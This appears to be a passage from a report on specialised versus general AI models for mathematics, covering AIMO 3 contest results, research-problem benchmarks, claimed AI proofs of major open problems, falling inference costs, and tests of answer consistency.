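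*Easy to Guess, Hard to Verify* (Nakago, 2026) describes another entry, from the Japanese company Sakana AI. Nakago's team found it easy to improve a model of about 20 billion parameters with the mathematics data that researchers share, but very difficult to improve one with more than 100 billion. The larger model has probably already learned most of what such data can teach. This fits the results for Qwen2-Math, where the smallest model gained most on grade-school problems.

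Nobody reached the 47 points required for the largest prize. The contest organisers found that gpt-oss-120b solved about 45.5 problems at least once in 20 tries, and about 49 at least once in 100 tries. The untuned model could therefore already find nearly all the answers, but it had trouble recognising which of its answers was right. Further training might help with that.

The ranking is a poor guide to which model is best, because luck had a large effect on scores. Nakago calculates that if 200 teams entered a method with widely varying scores, about four would reach 45, a score that a steadier method with a better average would almost never reach. Štefánik, Mondorf and colleagues (2026) state in a footnote to *AIMO Interpretability Challenge* that a model with only eight billion parameters was among the three highest-ranked in AIMO 3. They give no score for it, and the claim is hard to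 reconcile with gpt-oss-20b's 31 points.

### Research mathematics

First Proof, a project run by mathematicians, tests AI systems on research problems that people have solved but not published. Its *Third Batch Benchmark* (2026) lists the models used by the five entrants in October 2026, and none used a separate mathematics model. One entrant was OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra alone. The other four were harnesses, meaning programs that call one or more models repeatedly and manage their work. Anthropic's harness, for example, is a set of proof-writing instructions for its general model Claude Opus 5.5. Much of the specialisation that developers used to put into a model's parameters is now in the software around a general model.

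About 30 referees marked the answers without knowing which system wrote them. GPT-6 Astra alone solved seven of the ten problems for $36, according to First Proof (2026). The ProofCouncil harness, which combined models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, solved nine for $1,888. The harness running Kimi K3, an open model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, cost about $2,000 and solved none. K3's predecessor, Kimi K2.6, leads the AIME 2026 table above, so a near-perfect contest score is evidently a poor guide to performance on research problems.

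Outside such tests, AI systems have settled some of the best-known problems in mathematics. In September 2026 OpenAI's agents took 88 hours to find a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem about fluid flow. *Did AI Just Solve One of Mathematics' Biggest Problems?* (Awan, 2026) describes the work and the dispute over credit. In October the company published results on 372 of about 4,000 open problems it had given to an unreleased model. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that 63% of the 372 are full solutions and that 42% come with a complete proof in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. It very roughly estimates the computing cost at $100 to $1,000 per result. Late in the year Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, and the company's model Claude proved the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about prime numbers. AIAIAI.FYI's *Math*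 page lists the proof as checked in Lean in under 48 hours.

It is only partly clear whether these were general models. OpenAI describes the system that won gold at the 2025 IMO as "a general-purpose reasoning model", but that description doesn't cover the unreleased model of October 2026. Claude is Anthropic's general series, but the version that worked on the Riemann hypothesis may have had extra mathematical training. The word "general" is also used loosely. Scientific American calls ChatGPT-5.5 Pro, a product for the general public, "tuned for math" and describes it as several models combined. Still, the strongest systems anyone can buy for research mathematics in late 2026 are general products.

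### Small specialised models and falling prices

The usual argument for a small specialised model is that it does one job as well as a large general model for much less money, but the saving doesn't last long. The research group Epoch AI estimated in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (September 2026) that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score falls about 13-fold a year. At that rate, if a specialised model costs a tenth as much to run as the general model that matches it, a general model with the same score will cost as little in about 11 months.

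*The Price of Progress* (2025) cites estimates that the cost of a correct answer fell 24.5-fold a year on MATH-500 but only 3.23-fold on AIME 2024. At those rates, the tenfold saving would last under nine months on the easier test and almost two years on the harder one. Specialised models also get cheaper if someone keeps retraining them from newer parent models, but every retraining costs money. To train its proof specialist, NVIDIA used 512 GPUs for the imitation stage and 1,088 for reinforcement learning.

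A specialised model isn't the obvious choice even for someone who must run a model on their own machine, for privacy or because there is no internet connection. Epoch AI, in its review of 2025, found that the best open models for a consumer graphics card trail the leading models by a year or less on general tests, and the AIME 2026 table includes general models with four billion parameters that score above 80%. A specialised model makes most sense for someone who has a large, steady supply of one kind of problem and has tested a small model and found it too weak. It can also make sense for people who need proofs from open models and can pay for long searches, as NVIDIA's team did.

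### Best and consistent performance

A price per correct answer is misleading if the model gets the same problem right on one day and wrong on the next. Kelly and colleagues at Google published *Humanity's First Exam* in November 2026 to measure this inconsistency. They built its 544 questions, which people find easy, from questions that some model had got wrong. Of the 18 models they tested, the best five answered 96% to 98% correctly on a single try. Those five averaged 86% when a question counted only if the model was right across repeated tries and close variants.

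Random mistakes could explain a gap like that without any deeper failure. A model that is right 97% of the time, with its mistakes spread at random, would get all five tries right on 0.97⁵, or about 86%, of the questions. However, the lower figure is the relevant one for someone who uses the answers without checking them.

Visual perception, rather than mathematics, accounted for 73% of the errors, and longer reasoning helped much less with perception than with text. DeepSeekMath and Qwen2.5-Math take only text, so they couldn't attempt the questions with pictures. No published consistency test of this kind compares a specialised model with its parent on new mathematics problems, though *UGMathBench* came close in 2025 with its three versions of each university problem.

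Strong mathematical models are inconsistent too. Across Nitarach's 21 identical entries to AIMO 3, gpt-oss-120b's score varied by as much as eight problems out of 50. Štefánik and colleagues write programs that change the numbers in olympiad problems, and they report that the new versions can systematically mislead Qwen models, GPT 5.2 and Gemini Pro. They have since started a contest to predict, from a model's internal activity, which problems it will still solve after the numbers change. Their two trial methods, tested on a model with eight billion parameters, predicted this correctly 58% and 69% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.
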